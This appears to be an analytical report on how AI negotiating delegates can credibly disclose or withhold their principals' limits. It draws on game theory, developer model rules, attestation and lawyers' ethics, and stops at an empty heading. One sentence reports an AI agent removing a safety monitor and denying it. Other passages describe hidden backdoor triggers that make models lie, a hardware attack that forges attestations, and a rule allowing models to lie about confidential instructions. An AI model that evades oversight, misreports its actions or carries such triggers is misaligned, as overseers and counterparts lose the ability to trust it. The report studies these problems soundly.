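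A greedier seller gives buyers less reason to reveal their values. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) studies a seller with no costs who names a final price. A buyer who proves that its value is $700 has to pay $700 and gains nothing, so in one equilibrium all buyers stay silent and face the usual price of $500. In another, the seller assumes that any silent buyer has a value of $1,000 and charges that much. Buyers then gain nothing from silence either, so they may as well prove their values, and the seller takes the whole surplus.

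If a buyer can only disclose everything or stay silent, it never does better against this seller than it would if nobody could prove anything. Suppose the seller charges silent buyers a price p. Every buyer with a value above p stays silent, because it would gain nothing by revealing its value. The seller's best price for a group that includes all these buyers is never below $500.

### Silence that gives nothing away

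A delegate can avoid these inferences by refusing every question about its limit, whatever that limit is. If buyers with values of $100 and $900 both always refuse, the seller learns nothing from a refusal. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Sally knows which of two tasks needs doing. Rayco will hire her as a highly paid manager if she keeps this private, but will hire her for the task itself, at a lower salary, if she tells. She can point out that her refusal reveals nothing, because she would rather keep the answer private whichever task it is. Farrell and Rabin argue that Rayco would have to misunderstand plain English to infer anything from her refusal.

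This reasoning works without commitment if the seller would take the whole surplus, because no buyer then gains by giving its exact value. If the seller would charge half the buyer's value, a buyer with a value of $100 would want to reveal it and pay only $50. Silence then protects the other buyers only if the rule also stops this one from answering. The developer therefore has to fix the rule before the delegate learns its principal's limit, and sellers must be able to check that the rule has no exceptions. The rule also has to cover related questions. If a delegate says "yes" when it has another offer and "I don't discuss that" when it doesn't, sellers will soon take the refusal to mean no.

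Without a binding rule, a seller may be able to force an answer. In another example from Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, a seller of two goods asks which one the buyer values more and says it will take silence to mean the first. The buyer does best to answer, and the seller's average profit rises from $335 to $339. The $4 comes from the buyer, whose average gain falls from $15 to $11.

Ronald Dye argued in 1985 that silence may also be safe when listeners doubt that the silent party knows the answer. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) applies the idea to companies. When managers say nothing, investors can't tell whether they have bad news or no news, so managers disclose only some of what they know.

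Suppose the example of the four bicycles now has two bicycles of each kind, and only one of each pair has a mechanic's report. The four bicycles without reports are worth $2,000 in total. If the sellers with reports on the $200 and $400 bicycles also stay silent, the six bicycles without a visible report are worth $2,600, or about $433 each. The seller with a report on a $400 bicycle therefore does better by hiding the report, and unravelling stops.

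But this protection fails if buyers know that the seller never lies, because it only works when sellers without a report can't prove they have none. A delegate that never lies can prove it by saying "I don't have one", which a delegate with a report couldn't say. Buyers would pay sellers who say this $500, silence would again suggest bad news, and the price for silent sellers would fall back to $200. To prevent this, delegates without a report would also have to refuse to say so, which again requires a rule with no exceptions.

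Unravelling can also stop because listeners have limited time. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can absorb only a few facts, a salesman can report the best ones and the buyer will assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Limited time is a less convincing reason for leaving facts out when the buyer is a software agent that can read the entire file.

### Saying something true without saying everything

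A delegate can also reveal part of the truth. In their main example, Ali and colleagues let the buyer prove that its value lies within a range without proving the exact figure. If we scale this example to the bicycle, the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, the seller's cost is zero, and the seller names a final price.

If the buyer can't prove anything, a price of p brings a sale with probability (1,000 − p)/1,000. The seller's average revenue is p(1,000 − p)/1,000, which reaches its maximum of $250 at a price of $500. Half of the buyers purchase the bicycle and gain an average of $250 each, so the average gain over all buyers is $125. The other half go without the bicycle, although the seller has no use for it.

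Now suppose buyers whose values are at most $500 can prove it by saying "my value is at most $500". The seller's best price for them is $250, and those with values above $250 buy. Silent buyers must have values above $500, so the seller still charges them $500, and they lose nothing by being identified. The average gain across all buyers rises to $156.25, and the seller's average revenue rises to $312.50.

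Buyers can also halve the limit repeatedly. Those with values of up to $250 say "at most $250", those with values of up to $125 say "at most $125", and so on. Now only buyers with values between $250 and $500 say "at most $500". In every group, the seller charges the lowest value and everyone buys. Half of all buyers pay $500, a quarter pay $250, an eighth pay $125, and so on, for an average price of $333.33. The average value is $500, so buyers gain $166.67 on average.

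| What the buyer says | Buyers who purchase | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or nothing the seller believes | 50% | $125.00 | $250.00 |
| Its exact value, with proof | 100% | $0 | $500.00 |
| "At most $500", with proof, when true | 75% | $156.25 | $312.50 |
| The lowest true limit from $500, $250, $125 and so on, with proof | 100% | $166.67 | $333.33 |
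| "At most $500", whatever its value, to a seller who believes it | 75% | $281.25 | $187.50 |

Ali and colleagues prove that no other set of statements gives the buyer a higher average gain. For the seller to charge the lowest value in a group, that value must be at least half of the highest, since otherwise the seller does better to charge more and lose some sales. Let the top group run from a fraction λ of $1,000 up to $1,000. A share 1 − λ of buyers then pay λ, and the rest face the same problem on a smaller scale. The average price P, as a fraction of $1,000, is therefore

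P = (1 − λ)λ + λ²P, so P = λ/(1 + λ).

This is lowest when λ is as small as possible. The smallest possible λ is one half, which makes P one third.

These statements help the buyer because they don't reveal its exact value. A buyer with a value of $300 who says "at most $500" pays $250 and keeps $50. If it proves that its value is exactly $300, it pays $300 and keeps nothing. Saying "at most $300" doesn't help either, because the seller isn't expecting that statement, assumes the highest value it allows and charges $300. Unravelling doesn't occur, because even the buyer with the lowest value in a group can't gain by being more precise. A buyer with a value just above $250 pays $250 as part of the group and would pay slightly more if it revealed its value.

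If a strategic bargainer says its value is "at most $500", the seller has no reason to believe it, because a buyer with a value of $900 would say the same to get the bicycle for $250. If every buyer said it and the seller believed them all, the seller's average revenue would fall to $187.50, $62.50 less than if it ignored them. So the seller ignores them and charges $500. A buyer with a value of $300 then goes without the bicycle even though its claim was true, and the seller loses a $250 sale.

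Being able to prove such ranges doesn't guarantee that the honest buyer does better. In one equilibrium, the seller treats silence as proof of a $1,000 value, and every buyer reveals its exact value. A delegate's designer therefore has to make the delegate's words credible and also make sure that sellers understand what its silence means.

### Who gains from credible speech, and who loses

In the equilibrium with repeated halving, only buyers with values below $500 gain. Buyers with higher values still pay $500, and the seller earns more. Ali and colleagues compare this to student and pensioner discounts, where a card proves that someone belongs to a group that tends to have less to spend, but doesn't reveal exactly what that person would pay.

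Sellers with high costs benefit in the same way. Suppose a buyer who values the bicycle at $1,000 makes a final offer to a seller whose cost could be anything from $0 to $1,000. The buyer's best offer is $500. If the seller can prove that its cost is at least $500, the best offer rises to $750, and a seller with a cost of $600 can accept, though it would have refused $500.

A real alternative is also worth more when the other side believes in it. Suppose the buyer who values the bicycle at $700 really can get another one for $450. If the seller, whose cost is $400, believes this, they can settle halfway between $400 and $450, at $425, and each is $25 better off than if the buyer went elsewhere. If the seller suspects a bluff and holds out, as before, the buyer goes elsewhere and neither gets the $25.

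Competition can make even full disclosure worthwhile. Ali and colleagues consider a buyer who must buy from one of two sellers but may prefer one seller's product. If the strength of that preference ranges from 0 to 2 in units of price, both sellers charge 2 without disclosure. A buyer with a strong preference tells only the less favored seller, which cuts its price to zero to attract the buyer. The favored seller infers the strong preference from the buyer's silence, but it must compete with a price of zero, so it charges 1. A buyer with no preference tells both sellers and pays nothing.

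Credible speech hurts those with bad news, such as an honest buyer who has found no other bicycle. Once buyers with real offers routinely mention them, the seller can take this buyer's silence as a sign that it has none. If the seller charges half of what it thinks a buyer would pay, buyers who value the bicycle highly also lose, because the seller raises the price for silent buyers as others reveal lower values.

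When both sides can prove what they say, they may avoid the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite found unavoidable for strategic parties. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser cite work by Mao, Paes Leme and Wang in which a buyer and a seller can both disclose verifiable information, and every worthwhile sale goes through if they exchange it in the best way. Someone still has to design that exchange and persuade buyers and sellers to use it, including those who would earn more by keeping quiet.

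## How can the other side know that a delegate is honest?

Saying "my value is at most $500" lowers the price only if the seller knows that the buyer couldn't say it falsely. Thomas Schelling illustrates what such a commitment requires in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house that the owner would sell for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the owner can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

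The owner has to know about the bet before they agree on a price. If the buyer keeps it secret, the owner may hold out for $18,000 and the sale will fall through. The buyer must also be unable to get out of the bet. If the third party is his brother, who would never collect the money, the owner can ignore it. Schelling added that an agent can commit its principal in the same way, if the other side can see the agent's instructions and that they are hard to change.

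A promise of honesty has to meet the same conditions. The seller must be able to see that the buyer's delegate can't lie, and the buyer must not be able to change that secretly afterwards.

### Instructions that the other side can't see

In *Observable Contracts* (1991), Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai studied principals who hire agents under contracts that everyone can read. A contract could, for example, pay the agent a fixed fee if the principal's gain reaches a stated target, and nothing otherwise. The agent then has no reason to seek more than the target. They proved that two principals can use such contracts to reach any efficient outcome that both prefer to the equilibrium they would have reached without agents. In the prisoner's dilemma over the bicycle, two strategic bidders average $70.31 each and two truthful ones average $83.33, so readable contracts could let both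 principals average $83.33.

Michael Katz asked in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) what happens when the contracts are secret. Each principal then writes whatever contract does best against the conduct it expects from the other side, and the other side knows this. If the agents simply do what their contracts reward, the possible outcomes are the same as if the principals had played the game themselves. (Katz also found exceptions. An agent who dislikes risk, for example, may behave differently from its principal in a way that the other side can predict without seeing the contract.)

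Suppose the buyer announces that its delegate is a truthful bidder, and the seller believes this and sends a truthful bidder too. The buyer can secretly tell its delegate to bid two-thirds of its value, which raises the buyer's average gain from $83.33 to $111.11 and cuts the seller's to $37.04. A seller who can't see the delegate's instructions will expect this and ignore the announcement, so each side's average gain will return to $70.31.

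The same thing happens to a delegate that promises only not to lie. If its principal could have secretly told it to lie, a seller will ignore the delegate's "at most $500" just as it would ignore a bluffer's. In the previous section's example of a seller who names the price, this costs the seller an average of $62.50 per meeting, twice what it costs the buyer. The seller therefore has good reason to help pay for a way to prove that the delegate is honest.

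Better ways to prove a delegate's instructions make honest delegates possible, but they also make stubborn ones more effective. The buyer could show the seller a delegate that can make only one offer. If that offer were half the buyer's value, the buyer would earn an average of $83.33 per meeting, by the same calculation as for the invented rival bicycle, and the seller would earn $41.67. The buyer would gain the same amount if both sides were truthful, but the stubborn delegate doesn't need the seller's cooperation. If both sides send delegates like this, however, many worthwhile sales fall through.

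### What developers say their models will do

The least demanding evidence is a developer's public statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with". The rule covers white lies and false impressions created with technically true statements, and it applies even to people Claude isn't working for. The constitution gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. On the five-point honesty scale that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used, this rules out both outright lies and misleading truths. Claude may still decline to reveal things, so a delegate can keep its principal's limit private.

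OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), told the model not to mislead "the user, developer, or third parties" by default, whether by making false statements or by withholding important information. But an explicit instruction from a user or developer could override this. A buyer willing to pay more could write, "If the seller asks, say that I can't go above $500," and the Model Spec would require the delegate to comply. OpenAI warned that using its models to mislead others might break its usage policies, so the buyer could lose their account, but only after the delegate had lied to the seller.

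In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Users can still explicitly override any rule at the level where the 2025 version put the ban on lying. Unless OpenAI has moved that ban to a higher level, a seller who learns only that a delegate runs on an OpenAI model can't conclude that it won't bluff.

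The 2025 version also contained an exception for questions that a model can't answer without revealing protected information. The model should preferably refuse, but it may lie as a last resort. In OpenAI's example, the model has a strictly confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". If a user quotes the start of the instruction and asks whether the model has seen those words recently, yes or no, the model may answer "no". OpenAI reasons that a persistent questioner could use refusals to reconstruct the secret. A seller could find a buyer's limit in much the same way by asking "Would you pay $500? $600? $650?" If a developer marks that limit as confidential, a delegate might therefore treat a false answer as permitted. OpenAI expected such cases to be extremely rare and didn't allow lies to protect information that a model merely assumes is confidential. In another of its examples,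 the model uses the safer kind of silence described in the previous section, declining a question that it would have declined whatever its instructions were.

Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules of action, which he contrasts with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. A short rule without exceptions is easier for a counterpart to check. A delegate that uses good judgment about honesty may behave better in unusual cases, but a seller can't easily tell whether the current negotiation is one of them.

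Both documents describe what the developer wants, and the models may not live up to it. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in the week before the new version came out that an agent of its own had got rid of a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. (A later section covers how honest current models are in negotiations.) Anthropic says that its constitution covers only its general-access models, and that it has specialized models that the constitution doesn't fully fit. Sellers usually have no way of knowing which model they are talking to.

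### Proving which model and which instructions are running

A model's name is weak evidence even when nobody means to deceive. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with answers from the models Meta had released. Eleven of the services gave measurably different answers.

Some processors can provide better evidence because they contain a secret key installed by the manufacturer. When a program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs the fingerprint with the key. The seller's software checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with a published one. Engineers call this remote attestation. If the fingerprint covers both the model and its instructions, the seller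 can confirm that the instructions include "never state a false limit" and don't include "unless it would save more than $100". The buyer's limit can stay private, because the published instructions can leave a blank for the buyer to fill in.

The blank is also a weakness, since a buyer can enter a false limit, which the delegate will repeat in good faith. Another weakness is that the buyer may have physical possession of the computer. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read data travelling between the processor and its memory and extracted keys that let them forge attestations. A seller therefore has more reason to trust a delegate that runs in a reputable data center than one in the buyer's office.

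Attestation must also cover each message. Otherwise the buyer could show the seller an honest delegate's attestation while a different program writes the messages. The delegate can prevent this by signing everything it sends. The buyer could also phone the seller personally and bluff, but the seller can decide to ignore anything that doesn't come from the delegate.

Cryptography can do a similar job without trusted hardware. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang showed how to prove that a particular language model produced an answer without revealing the model's parameters. For a model with 13 billion parameters, generating the proof took almost 15 minutes. That delay would be acceptable for a single final offer on a house but too long for every message in a negotiation over a bicycle.

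All of these methods identify the program, but they don't show how it will behave. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers and see that it will obey its instruction not to lie. Testing helps, but a dishonest developer could train a model to lie only when it meets a particular phrase. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, whoever trains a model can hide a trigger that no feasible amount of testing will find. The seller must either trust the developer or insist that a simpler program handle the statements that matter. A few dozen lines of ordinary code could store the buyer's limit and block any message that contradicts it, at least when the limit is a number and the message makes a plain claim about it.

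### Delegates that read each other's code

If the delegates are simple enough programs, they can inspect each other. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) considers players who submit computer programs, each of which can read the other's text before it acts. To bargain over the bicycle, a principal might submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, bid truthfully. Otherwise, make the usual shaded offer."

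Two copies of this program bid truthfully and earn an average of $83.33 each. A principal who submits anything else faces shaded offers and can earn at most $70.31, so neither principal gains by switching. A strategic buyer would earn $111.11 against a truthful seller, but can't do so here because the seller's program asks truthfully only if the buyer's program bids truthfully. Making each side's honesty depend on the other's is essential in a prisoner's dilemma, where, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes, no one-sided commitment will bring about mutual cooperation.

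But comparing the texts is too strict, because two honest delegates will fail the test if one programmer writes "ask" where the other writes "offer". Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) suggests a more forgiving test. With a small probability, say 1%, the delegate is truthful without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. If the other program works the same way, its simulated copy may start a simulation of its own, and so on, until one copy hits the 1% chance and is truthful. Each copy above it is then truthful too, and so are the two real delegates. Against a program that always shades its bids, the delegate is truthful only 1% of the time. The programs don't have to match word for word, but each must be able to run the other.

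These programs determine what the delegates do, but bargainers also have private information. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended the approach to cover this in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). In their model, a delegate can commit to reveal its private information only if the other side's commitment meets its conditions, and can make its later actions depend on what both sides reveal. They give conditions under which such delegates can reach fully efficient outcomes without a mediator, and adapt Oesterheld's method to build programs that do this approximately.

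In the bicycle sale, the commitment about later actions matters as much as the commitment to disclose. Suppose the buyer's limit is $700 and the seller's cost is $400. If both sides committed only to revealing these figures, the seller could learn the buyer's limit and then refuse to take less than $690. The buyer's delegate should therefore disclose only to a program that is also bound to a price halfway between the two figures, here $550. If it finds no such program, it keeps its limit private and makes its usual shaded offer. If the seller's cost were $500, shading on both sides would prevent the sale, as in the earlier example, but two disclosing delegates would settle at $600.

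DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that what a delegate discloses is true. In practice, a program can prove that it is revealing the number its principal typed in, but not that the number is right.

Commercial delegates are also far from being able to read each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* points out that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that differently built agents may not be able to process each other's commitments. A company that spent a great deal on a negotiating model won't want to give a rival a copy to simulate. It might be more realistic to run both delegates in a data center that neither side controls, and release only the agreed price or the fact that there was no deal. The parties would need to trust the operator or its hardware's attestation, but wouldn't have to see each other's code.

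### Audits, penalties and reputation

A delegate's principal can make lying risky instead of proving in advance that the delegate can't lie. An auditor could compare the delegate's messages with its instructions. This is easier with software than with a human negotiator, whose client's true limit may never have been written down. If the delegate said it could pay at most $500 but its instructions set the limit at $800, the auditor has found a lie. A half-truth about the price of another bicycle is harder to judge.

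The penalty needed to deter a lie depends on how much the lie would gain and how often sales are audited. In the example where the seller names the price, a false "at most $500" saves the buyer $250. If an auditor checks every sale and catches every lie, a penalty of slightly more than $250 is enough. If the auditor checks one sale in fifty, the penalty has to exceed 50 × $250, or $12,500, which is more than twelve times what the best bicycle is worth to anyone. Few people would risk that much over a second-hand bicycle, and few courts would enforce such a penalty. For small sales, audits will work only if they are cheap enough to cover most transactions.

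Losing a reputation for honesty can deter lying as a fine would. Being believed is worth an average of $31.25 per meeting to this buyer, the difference between $156.25 and $125. If a liar is always caught and nobody believes it again, a lie that gains $250 pays only when the buyer expects fewer than eight further meetings. If the chance of being caught is one in fifty, honesty pays only when the buyer expects more than 400 further meetings, which is more bicycle purchases than most people will ever make. Taking interest into account would raise both figures.

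A developer whose delegates bargain for thousands of people can reach 400 meetings in a day, so it has much more to lose than any of its users. But a user who tells the delegate to bluff keeps the whole $250 and bears almost none of the damage to the developer's reputation. The developer can protect that reputation only if it doesn't let users override the ban on lying. It must also want to be known for honesty towards the other side, even though its customers may prefer to pay for a delegate that gets them better prices.

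*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a report for the Swedish business site Realtid, describes how Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents to American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client, and point to the licensing exams that brokers and advisers take. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need something similar, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Certification of this kind would show clients that the agent is competent and loyal, but a seller would still need to know whether it tells the truth to people who aren't its clients.

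### Lawyers as a precedent

People who hire lawyers to bargain for them face the same difficulty in persuading the other side that their representative will play fair. Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) that lawyers can sometimes solve it. Two people in a lawsuit often face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would save money if they shared the relevant documents and made reasonable offers, but each does better still by hiding documents while the other shares them. They may never meet in court again, so neither has a reputation to protect, but their lawyers do.

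Gilson and Mnookin imagine that each client chooses a lawyer before the dispute begins and tells the other side who it is. If both choose lawyers known for cooperating, the case proceeds cooperatively. If one client picks a "gladiator", the other can still switch to a gladiator before any harm is done. This makes it safe to choose a cooperative lawyer, much as a delegate can safely offer disclosure only to a counterpart that will also disclose. The commitment lasts because the lawyer would lose future business by cheating and the other side would notice if the client dismissed the lawyer partway through.

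A lawyer's reputation stops being a reliable sign of honesty when one client matters too much. A lawyer who gets half of the year's income from a single company may sacrifice a good name to keep that client. Misconduct can also be hard to recognize. A missing document, for example, may be an honest mistake. Gilson and Mnookin found cooperative reputations most plausible among divorce lawyers, who tend to work in small local communities, meet each other repeatedly and have many clients who each provide little of their income. An AI developer with millions of users depends even less on any one of them, but it may depend heavily on a few large business customers.

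In 1990 the Minneapolis divorce lawyer Stuart Webb began to offer a stronger commitment, now called collaborative law. Both spouses and both lawyers sign an agreement to negotiate openly and provide relevant information. If either spouse goes to court, both lawyers must withdraw and the couple have to pay new ones. This gives the lawyers no reason to let the talks fail, and both sides can see the agreement because they have signed it. But the agreement penalizes going to court rather than lying. The penalty also falls on both spouses, so a richer spouse can pressure a poorer one who can't afford a second lawyer by threatening to end the talks.

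Ordinary professional rules are less help to someone who wants to prove their honesty. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, on which most states base their own, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to others. But its official commentary says that under accepted conventions of negotiation, estimates of price or value and statements about a client's intentions for an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer whose client would pay $700 can therefore usually say "My client won't go above $500" without breaking the rule. The association confirmed this reading in 2006, in Formal Opinion 06-439. The same opinion says that an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee while knowing that it would cost $20.

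A negotiator runs more legal risk by inventing a rival bidder than by misstating a limit. In *Beavers v. Lamplighters Realty* (1976), an Oklahoma appeals court let a house buyer sue for fraud after an estate agent made up a competing buyer to hurry him. In the double auction over the bicycle, a believed lie about a rival offer was worth $13 to the buyer, while a believed lie about the limit was worth about $30. American legal practice thus tolerates the lie that was worth more. The usual defense is that experienced negotiators don't believe statements about limits. If so, false statements do little harm, but an honest lawyer can't convey a true limit either. A delegate that follows lawyers' rules would not be honest in the sense used here.

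Scott Peppet proposed in *Lawyers' Bargaining Ethics, Contract, and Collaboration* (2005) that lawyers who wanted to could agree by contract to hold each other to a stricter standard of honesty, while others continued as before. A similar arrangement would suit software delegates. Their developers could offer a mode that forbids stating false limits and record in the contract that both sides are using it.

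### A document signed by the user

The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was seeking advice from law firms about how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome, citing two people familiar with the company's thinking. According to a summary of the report in 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), Anthropic is studying the "negotiation norms" that models should follow with each other, and considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation and how wary it should be of other agents. The company wants agents to be sceptical without being excessively suspicious. Anthropic declined to comment.

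The company has explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, according to a person close to the company. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. But Anthropic said in April that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf didn't yet exist.

The reports don't specify whether the other side would see the document. If only the user and Anthropic have it, it may prevent disputes about what the agent had authority to do, but by Katz's argument it can't make a seller trust the agent. If the seller does see it, the document should set out the rules of conduct but leave out the price limit, which the buyer wants to keep private. The buyer could also sign the document and then give the agent different instructions, so the seller would want some proof that the agent is operating under the signed rules.

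Even without technical proof, a signature could help by making the buyer easier to sue. Schelling observed that a company's right to be sued gives it the power to make a promise, because nobody would do business with a company that could break its word without penalty. If a buyer signs "My agent will not misstate my limit, and I will pay for any loss if it does", the seller has a reason to believe the agent. This reason is strong when the deal is for a house or a supply contract. For a $550 bicycle, a lawsuit would cost more than the seller lost from the lie, so the seller would have to rely on the developer or the marketplace to pay compensation without a lawsuit.

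## What if people mislead their own delegates?

A signed agreement or a processor's attestation can show that a delegate faithfully passes on the limit its principal gave it, but not that the limit is true. A buyer who would pay $700 can tell the delegate $550, and the delegate will tell the seller that its principal won't pay more than that. The statement is false, but the delegate hasn't lied, because it has no way of knowing the buyer's real limit.

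The buyer may not have lied either, because "Don't pay more than $550" is an instruction, and a principal can set any limit. A careful delegate would therefore say "I have authority to pay up to $550", which is true however much the buyer values the bicycle. But the seller then learns only what limit the buyer chose to give the delegate.

### Back to the double auction

Suppose both sides send delegates that disclose the limits their principals gave them and settle halfway between the two, provided the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's. If both principals brief honestly, each gains an average of $83.33 per meeting. But these are the rules of the double auction, with briefings in place of sealed offers, so each principal does best to give its delegate the offer it would have made there. The $700 buyer gives a limit of $550, a seller with a cost of $400 gives $516.67, and the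 delegates settle at $533.33. Each side's average gain falls back to $70.31, which is $13.02 less than with honest briefings. If the buyer's stated limit is below the seller's, the delegates honestly report that no deal is possible, even when a sale would have benefited both principals.

A principal who briefs honestly anyway does even worse if the other side knows this and shades, averaging the truthful bidder's $37.04. Another rule for dividing the surplus wouldn't solve the problem. Armstrong proved in *Lying in negotiations* that every bargaining rule is vulnerable to lies from someone who knows the other side's preferences.

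False briefings also undermine the statements that helped honest buyers when the seller names the price. If a buyer who values the item at $900 can get their delegate to say "at most $500" in good faith, sellers will ignore the statement as they would ignore a bluffer's.

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) proves that the equivalence holds generally. People who brief delegates are still playing the original game, but they can make only the moves that some briefing would produce. A principal can gain at most the difference between the delegate's result when told the truth and the best result any other briefing could produce.

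Suppose the seller's principal uses the equilibrium briefing, which is never below $250. If the $700 buyer truthfully briefs $700, the buyer's delegate buys in 67.5% of meetings at an average price of $587.50, for an average gain of $75.94 per meeting. If the buyer briefs $550 instead, the delegate buys in only 45% of meetings, but the average price falls to $475 and the average gain rises to $101.25. Lying to the delegate therefore earns the buyer an extra $25.31 per meeting.

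The temptation disappears if the delegate is what Dube calls loyal, meaning it already makes the best move for its principal. If the buyer truthfully reports a limit of $700, a loyal delegate keeps it private and offers $550. If the buyer instead claimed a limit of $550, the delegate would shade that too and offer $450, reducing the buyer's average gain from $101.25 to $90. A principal therefore has good reason to be truthful with a delegate that shades but to mislead one that discloses. Either way, each principal averages $70.31. Conditional disclosure loses its whole advantage when principals can mislead their delegates, but a non-lying delegate that keeps its principal's limit private does just as well as before.

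### Why a stricter rule for the delegate doesn't help

A developer might try to fix this by restricting the delegate further. Dube proves that, if the principal has a single best option, honest briefing is not the best policy under any restriction that moves the delegate away from that option after an honest briefing but leaves it available after some other briefing. For example, a rule that the delegate must disclose what it hears raises the $700 buyer's bid from $550 to $700, but the buyer can still get a bid of $550 by asking for it.

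Dube tested a restriction of this kind on 25 commercial language models from five providers. Each model bid for a client in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, against a rival whose bid could be anything from 0 to 300. Most of the models sensibly bid half of the value the client reported. Dube then applied a cap, unknown to the models, that kept only 40% of any part of a bid above 40. A client who truthfully reported a value of 200 would get a bid of 64 instead of 100. The same client could bring the bid back to 100 by claiming a value of 380. Clients could gain by overstating their value whichever model they used. Dube designed the cap and calculated the gains, and no human clients took part, so it is unclear how many people would notice or use the opportunity.

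Loyalty may also not be enough when delegates learn from repeated dealings with each other. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, consider two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. In their example, scaled up to dollars, each unit costs $50 to make, and the market price is $100 minus $1 for every unit the firms produce. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each earns about $278. If one claims a cost of $37.50, its agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the lying firm earns $312.50. If both firms lie as well as they can, each claims $40 and earns only $200.

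A company that negotiates with the same supplier every month could try something similar, giving its own delegate low figures now so that the supplier's agent learns to ask for less later. This wouldn't work for someone buying a single bicycle, because they won't negotiate with the seller again.

### Letting the delegate find the limit itself

A delegate could estimate its principal's limit from bank statements, messages and past purchases instead of asking. A buyer who wants to mislead this delegate has to behave as if their limit were different, which costs money. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator that learns from people's choices how large an incentive they need to choose sustainable options. Someone who would choose these options anyway can pretend to need a larger incentive, but only by making some choices they don't like.

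To convince its delegate that it won't pay $500, the $700 buyer would have to turn down a bicycle at that price, giving up a gain of $200. Against an honest seller, claiming a $500 limit earns this buyer $40 more per meeting than telling the truth, by the calculation at the start of the report. So the buyer gains from pretending only if it expects more than five further negotiations. This would deter most people who want a bicycle, but not a company that buys hundreds of them.

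Honest records can mislead too. A person who paid $300 for their last bicycle might have been willing to pay $600, so a purchase shows only the least it was worth to them. Refusals would show the most, but people rarely keep records of things they didn't buy. The principal may also control which accounts the delegate sees, and what a bicycle is worth to someone can change as soon as they get a job across town. A dealer's costs are easier to establish because there should be an invoice, although a private rebate from the manufacturer might not appear on it. (A later section covers how well agents learned people's preferences in Anthropic's Project Swap.)

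Even a perfect estimate of a principal's limit creates a risk for that principal. A buyer's delegate might take the buyer's limit from records and disclose it to a seller's delegate that repeats whatever the seller typed. The buyer would then again be a truthful bidder facing a strategic one. Conditional disclosure would therefore have to require the other delegate to show where its number came from, as well as which program it is running.

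### Written offers and penalties

A delegate can verify some facts without relying on the principal's word. If a shop has offered the buyer an equally good bicycle for $450, the delegate can ask the shop to confirm this in writing. The letter proves that the buyer wouldn't pay more than $450 elsewhere, without revealing how much the buyer values a bicycle. This kind of partial disclosure can help an honest buyer.

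The buyer could still ask a friend to write a sham offer for $300. Making the offer transferable would help prevent this. A seller with a cost of $400 would gladly take over an offer of an equally good bicycle for $300, and the friend would have to supply one or admit that the offer wasn't real. But written offers can't replace briefings altogether, because many buyers don't have an offer and no document records how much someone likes a particular bicycle.

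Penalties for misleading a delegate are hard to design because an auditor can't detect the lie by comparing the delegate's messages with its instructions. The false figure is in the instructions, so the two match. The auditor needs other evidence of the true limit, such as minutes showing that a company's board approved up to $700,000. But once companies know that auditors read the minutes, they can stop recording such figures.

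An auditor could instead watch what the buyer does next. Suppose the buyer puts down a deposit and loses it if, after telling their delegate that $550 is the limit, they pay $600 for a similar bicycle within a month. This never catches a successful lie, because a buyer who gets the bicycle for $533.33 has no reason to buy another. But the penalty makes it expensive for the buyer to go above $550 after the talks fail, so the seller has more reason to believe that $550 is final. Like the bet in Schelling's story about the house, the penalty makes a false limit more credible, although it was meant to deter the buyer from giving one.

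### Would people lie to a machine?

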